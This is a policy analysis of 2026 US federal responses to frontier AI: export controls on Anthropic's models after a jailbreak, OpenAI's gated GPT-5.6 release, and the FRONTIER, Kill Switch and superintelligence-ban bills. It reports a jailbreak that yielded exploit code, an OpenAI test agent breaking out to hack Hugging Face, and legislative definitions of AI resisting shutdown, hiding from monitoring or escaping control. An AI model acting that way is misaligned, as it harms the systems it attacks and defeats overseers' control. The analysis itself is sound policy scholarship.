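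On 12 June Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but said that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It said the new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often, and some users complained about this after Fable 5 returned, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

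Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Most of them were probably relying on public descriptions of the jailbreak. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one researcher who had seen the underlying work disputed the word "jailbreak" and called it defensive research. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with the company.

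Anthropic says CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. These statements are hard to reconcile, though strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. The published evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favours the company's account.

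The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, in which a model is judged by what it adds to what attackers can already do, from a capability-based approach, in which it is judged only by whether it has a dangerous ability. Suppose models already on sale can break 13 of the 14 test programs that Heron breaks. Restricting Heron then achieves little under the incremental-risk approach, because Heron lets attackers break only one more program. Under the capability-based approach, officials would judge Heron on all 14, and they would have nearly as much reason to restrict the other models.

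Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental approach. The capability-based approach also has a serious argument behind it, because officials cannot take a capability back once it has spread, and by the time they have proved it is new they may be too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Commerce did not say which approach it was using, so another developer could not tell whether pointing to its competitors' models would help.

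### What Lutnick cited

The letter was an is-informed letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. It cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export-control statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

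The regulation fits the letter poorly. It covers particular users from particular countries, but the letter applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including a British engineer working in San Francisco. The Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Commerce could reply that a jailbroken model might reach a hostile agency through any foreign customer. That would be a reason for a broad precaution, but it would apply equally to any other capable model sold abroad.

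An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. House members have pointed out that the next paragraph of the statute provides for interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's view that is-informed letters need no interagency review does not settle whether a letter can replace that process.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

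Suppose a designer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question. Her question goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back the answer. The law could treat the model's weights, the answer, or access to the running model as the export.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and sending them to Paris would clearly be an export. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would not affect the designer. It could affect a foreign employee who works with them in California, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

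The government's best argument is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Export regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 told the designer how to build one, the information would cross the border and she could use it. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and almost none of what people ask them involves controlled items. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

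Access is the hardest case for the government because the deemed-export rule applies to a foreigner in the United States only if there is a "release". In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, source code or internal design.

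Commerce could answer that a determined user can extract much of a model without seeing any of these. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities by querying it enough, giving that competitor access looks more like slowly transferring the technology.

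The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people generally cannot. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By analogy, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a release. The comparison is persuasive about how BIS has interpreted "release", but a court might treat distillation differently if it turned out to be much cheaper and more effective than reconstructing source code.

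BIS's earlier practice also weakens the case for controlling access. It had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. In November 2026, although the bill had not become law, BIS issued a rule controlling remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale doubts that BIS had the authority for every part of the rule.

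The November rule includes a new is-informed provision, but it applies to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally deleted the Biden-era control on model weights, which Trump's officials had not enforced. Commerce would therefore probably need another letter, based on the same contested reading, to restrict the next model quickly.

### A lawsuit and twelve questions

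Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that losing the model threatened its business. It also disputed that access was an export and invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February.

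The government would have had a good preliminary argument that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut Legion off, because Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving an American company with American employees. Legion could have answered that the order left Anthropic no other practical way to comply.

No judge decided either point, because Legion dropped the case after Fable 5 returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, so Commerce gave up little by lifting this one and kept its interpretation of the law.

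Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains 12 questions about the legal authority, the evidence, what Anthropic had to do to regain access, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They requested a reply by 26 June. Lutnick sent Anthropic its partial permission that day, but no reply to the members is publicly known.

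Kessler's testimony in July answered only some of these questions. He refused to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He gave no test result or threshold. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and the Texas Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global.

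### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

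OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5. OpenAI submitted customers' names to officials, who gave feedback, and planned to add more customers the following week. In its blog post, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said the government had to clear customers first. The announcement mentioned no published criteria for approving or refusing customers.

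The restriction was unnecessary by OpenAI's own standard, because the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, below the "Critical" cyber level in its framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but not produced a working one. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", but it accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

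CAISI did further tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the go-ahead. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of its own security testing.

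A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. The official cited the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any known order, but the statement is harder to reconcile with a process in which officials reviewed customers' names.

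| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Is-informed letter under export-control law | None; a request |
| Notice | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes to comply | At least two weeks of talks before the preview |
| Stated standard | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, with no threshold | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source, with no threshold |
| Duration | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | 13 days of limited access |
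| Review | Private negotiation; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | Tests and meetings; no order for a court to review |
| Effect | Anthropic withdrew both models, then brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier | Selected customers got the model first |

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Defense Department. In contract talks, it had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and said that military contractors could not do business with it. The department made its designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, as Harris and Cho explain in *US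 Federal Government And Anthropic*.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in the first week of June, and that Anthropic complained that nobody had told it promptly. Commerce sent its letter the following week.

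On 27 August the California judge struck down the first designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and administrative law. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Both rulings came after Anthropic had settled its dispute with Commerce, so the company negotiated without knowing whether it would win either case.

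The direct financial loss was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half a percent of its annualized revenue, which had reached $47 billion by May. The designation pressured Anthropic mainly by making contractors nervous and showing that the administration would use an unusual legal power against an American developer. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, which gave it another reason to end the June dispute quickly.

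Some critics see the export order as further punishment of Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This theory is weakened by the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials held back two weeks later. But they did so through a request rather than an order, and OpenAI had a better relationship with the administration. The public record does not show whether officials treated the companies differently out of hostility to Anthropic or, more simply, because OpenAI agreed to what they asked and, by their account, Anthropic did not.

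### Licensing without a statute

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has accused the government of turning old legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, also describes an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic actually needed a licence to give any foreigner access. OpenAI needed no licence, but it had just seen what Commerce could do to a developer that did not cooperate. In July Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order.

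The case for such tools is that officials had no other way to stop a release quickly. A voluntary agreement would not have given them that power, the June order disclaimed it, and California's law does not provide it. If Amazon had found a way to use Fable 5 against hospitals and Anthropic had refused to act, officials would have needed a tool that worked within hours. Commerce could also relax its letter in stages, which let some network defenders get Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. Congress could hardly have passed and amended a statute in 18 days.

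An export control restricts access by nationality, but the stated concern was hacking. Under the letter, an American criminal could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that American companies might also have to check whether foreign employees could reach such a model indirectly, through internal software that passed their requests to it.

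Secrecy made these problems worse. The public learned the letter's contents because journalists obtained copies, and the four House members had to ask which laws Lutnick had used. Commerce could have published its criteria for lifting the order without revealing how the jailbreak worked. If Larkfield had been about to release Heron that June, it could have learned from the two cases only that it should talk to officials early and avoid refusing them, not which test result would get its model restricted.

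Anthropic has started drafting a standard for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A common scale could help officials distinguish a minor flaw from an emergency, but companies that sell models would be writing it, and it does not specify the score at which the government should act.

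The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend a widely used model. Officials would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The June order ended sooner than that, though a deadline might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations. The written finding would have mattered more, because Commerce would have had to explain to Congress why it restricted Fable 5 while other models that could reportedly find the same flaws stayed on sale.

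## December 2025 to December 2026: Congress and the White House contest a federal statute

Six weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, two members of the House introduced a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model for 45 days, and for longer only with a written finding. The White House had spent the previous seven months trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

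### The White House acts against state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then used his existing powers to sign Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order assigned a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Justice Department also intervened in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, not the release of frontier models.

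Neither step displaced a state law on frontier models. Congress had passed no frontier statute for a state law to conflict with, so the department had to argue from the Constitution or from federal laws written for other purposes. The day after Trump signed the order, the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that only Congress could set a national framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Despite the pressure, New York finalized its frontier law in March 2026 and Illinois passed one that summer.

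On 20 March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the framework's seven priorities, which include protecting children, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and preempting "cumbersome" state laws. None is the testing or release of frontier models. The White House needed Congress to displace state law, but it kept release decisions for its own instruments.

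### From a June draft to H.R. 9925

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill to preempt state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her. On 4 June, just after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

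Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her office's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) uses the same word in a heading. For a developer, the practical result would be much the same as preemption, since similar federal duties would replace the state ones.

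Most early opposition concerned this trade. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling, and the Tech Oversight Project made the same complaint in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry associations among the supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the critics of the preemption clause. It also quotes Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI, who said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

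The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. In July, the House Science Committee cleared eleven bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, carries the same date. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction to June, when the discussion draft appeared. The draft had a three-year limit on preemption, which some later articles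 also attribute to the bill. The introduced text has no such limit, so its ban on state rules would last until Congress repealed it.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, which has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, which has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, would have to let a licensed outside body judge its safety practices.

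A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a tier. If Larkfield took in $6 billion over three years but spent only $8 billion on AI, it would be "large" and avoid the strictest duties. Because the bill counts spending, it also covers companies that the state laws miss. A start-up with $400 million in yearly revenue falls below the states' $500 million threshold, but would be "large" under the bill if it had spent $1 billion building its models.

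A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these numbers by regulation but not lower them. The official could exempt models that no longer seem dangerous, but could not extend coverage to the version of Heron trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if better algorithms made models of that size as capable as today's largest. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but only Congress could widen the FRONTIER Act's coverage.

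### Audits and incident reports

Like the Illinois law, the bill would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer had complied with its own framework. The auditor would have to report that Larkfield had released Heron in breach of its own 5% limit, but would not have to assess whether the limit was sensible. The Under Secretary would, however, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

An independent verification organization would have to assess whether the safety practices of each very large developer are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that no other companies would face this outside judgment. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers, which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any weakness. A verifier could lose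 its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The standard for these assessments is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. One way to read this is as a comparison of expected values. If B is the benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the protection is acceptable when

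B > p × L.

Suppose Heron is worth $3 billion to its users and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The protection is acceptable if p is below 3%. A verifier who estimates p at 1% would pass Larkfield, and one who estimates it at 5% would fail it. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say which is right. The standard also lets a more useful model carry more risk. If Heron were worth $6 billion, the cutoff would double to 6%. In 1958, Congress refused to allow this kind of weighing for carcinogenic food additives.

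The incident rules are more definite. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count even if nobody was hurt, whereas California generally requires death or injury in both cases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the bill, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That is a natural reading, but the bill does not define the term, and a company could argue that it had not lost control of a model it stopped within minutes.

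### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

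The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Larkfield on 1 June 2028. Larkfield has until 11 June to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If Larkfield asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 July. The provisional order lapses on 16 July at the latest. If the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order that day, it runs for another 90 days, until 14 October. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

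Each order would have to state how the developer can get it lifted, which the Anthropic letter did not do, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, their renewals and any decision to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If the Secretary lifted a provisional order after 18 days, as Commerce did with the Fable 5 restriction, no court could hear a non-constitutional challenge in that time, and the public would learn why the order had ended but might never see it.

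Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's most direct limit on executive discretion, and a company could sue to block an action that bypassed Section 8. However, the limit depends on the reason for the action. Lutnick's letter cited possible foreign military-intelligence use, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that export-control law still applied. The company would respond that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which the bill treats as enough for the limit to apply, but it might have little evidence of officials' motives.

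The bill does not clearly settle the dispute over incremental risk either. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which would favour a developer whose competitors' models can do the same. A separate clause excludes publicly accessible information, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could find the same flaws, so it would have relied on the first clause, and Commerce would have relied on the second.

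### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The sponsors' intention is clearer than the bill's wording, because a state might argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

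The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Its limits on the states have no delayed starting date, so they would apply on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, but the federal duty would not begin until 1 March 2028. The largest developers' assessments would start still later, a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier able to do the work, and would never start if the office licensed none. Companies would therefore gain from delay, the opposite of their position under the statutory hammers of 1984. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked that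 state laws survive until their federal replacements are ready.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would no longer displace state laws more protective than the federal one, only weaker ones. A federal limit of 72 hours for reporting an incident would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its rule.

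This comparison gets harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. California law protects employees who report dangers, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not, but California requires no audit. The outcome depends on whether judges compare whole laws or individual provisions. By the end of November, Trahan had released no bill text that would settle this.

The revision could also end the bill's bipartisan sponsorship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her changes included new disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The June deal had given companies one national rulebook in return for federal duties. A federal floor would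 keep those duties but let states add to them, so Republicans and companies would have less reason to support it.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, Broadband Breakfast reports. The attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, which the company said had prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation (using software flaws to break into systems). At least one of the models involved was not yet on sale.

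Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the breach as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. The breach gave the sponsors an occasion to introduce the bills but probably had little effect on their texts. The FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, and the printed text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

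### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a covered system, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to issue the rules within 90 days of enactment and revisit them every year. EPA had far more time for its hazardous-waste rules and still delivered them late. The bill includes no default rule that would take effect if CISA missed the deadline, so companies would then have no detailed duty to meet.

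A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold could exclude new models, which officials know least about. If Larkfield releases Heron on 1 September 2027 and earns $2 million a day from it, Larkfield will earn $244 million by the end of the year and will not be covered in 2028. It will earn $732 million in 2028 and become covered in January 2029, sixteen months after the release. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule.

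A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include an AI system resisting a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage also counts. Once the Secretary determines that such an incident has happened, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

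The order has no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It could get before a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but if it lost, the restriction could last indefinitely.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that its sponsors used to promote it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. OpenAI could also have argued that an unreleased model was not covered, because a model that nobody can buy earns no revenue. On testing, Homeland Security's best answer would have been that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in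 a controlled environment, so the test ended when the agents left the one OpenAI had built. The European Commission faces nearly the same argument under the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of it because it covers development and internal use, and its rule on loss of control has no exception for testing.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much more rigid rule in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

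The pause would work somewhat like a statutory hammer. Companies could not resume advanced development until the agency existed, so they would have to press the government to create it. The ban resembles the Delaney clause in that no benefit, however large, would justify a release. Its scope would depend heavily on whether a model had to meet one criterion or all of them. If speeding up AI research were enough on its own, the ban could cover coding models that laboratories already use every day. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer could avoid the ban by training the model to shut down reliably, even if it could still break into secured systems.

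| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the statute | Minimum coverage threshold of 10^26 operations; 72-hour reports; time limits on emergency orders | Types of incident; 15-day reports; maximum penalties | A ban on release and a pause on advanced development |
| Delegated | Minimum requirements for frameworks; licensing of verifiers; higher thresholds | Which companies and systems are covered; details of the shutdown capability | Protection of the public, to a new agency |
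| Who decides on a release | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an order | The developer, unless the Homeland Security Secretary issues an order after an incident | Congress, through the ban |
| Standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; an order requires imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has happened and the response is proportionate | A list of capabilities |
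| Review | A hearing decided within 30 days of the request; a court once the order is final | Reconsideration within five days; an appeals court | Mainly a constitutional challenge to the statute |

None of the three would make a developer pass a government test before releasing an ordinary frontier model. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes closer. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would require developers to participate in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying models above a computing threshold, with steep daily fines for noncompliance. Hawley treated voluntary review as a starting point for a statute rather than a substitute for one. He said in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

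### Companies ask for a law

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of the blueprint's three proposals as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Anthropic asked for a statutory process after Commerce shut off its models, and the six companies that signed the White House accord in September accepted that the accord's steps might later become law. The companies give up fairly little by taking these positions, since the state laws that OpenAI wanted to copy let each developer set its own limit on risk. The positions are weaker evidence of what the companies would accept if Congress proposed a common limit.

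The wider technology industry cared more about state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws. The three state frontier laws apply to a handful of developers, so they probably account for very little of it.

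Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress mostly opposed a new safety law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. It also quotes Trump's claim that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" After the Anthropic letter, this was partly true. Trump's claim sums up the case for executive discretion well, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody outside the government can tell when officials will use that power.

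Johnson's remark about China is a strong argument against a general pause, which could leave American developers idle while Chinese ones worked, but a much weaker one against audits or incident reports, which do not stop a company from training a model. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that Lieu's bill is inspired by science fiction and would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A sudden shutdown could harm hospitals or utilities that depend on a model. The bill directs the department to consider this risk when it writes the rules, and lists switching to a backup system or an earlier model as one possible measure.

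### The midterms and the position in December

On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both houses. Lau and colleagues give the result as at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills and land rather than model releases.

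The new Democratic majorities can bring a bill to the floor but cannot override a veto alone. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a vote by refusing to close debate.

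Lieu still wanted his bill passed before the Congress ended on 3 January, after which any bill that had not passed would have to start again. House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He was also drafting a wider bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a floor vote in December. In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

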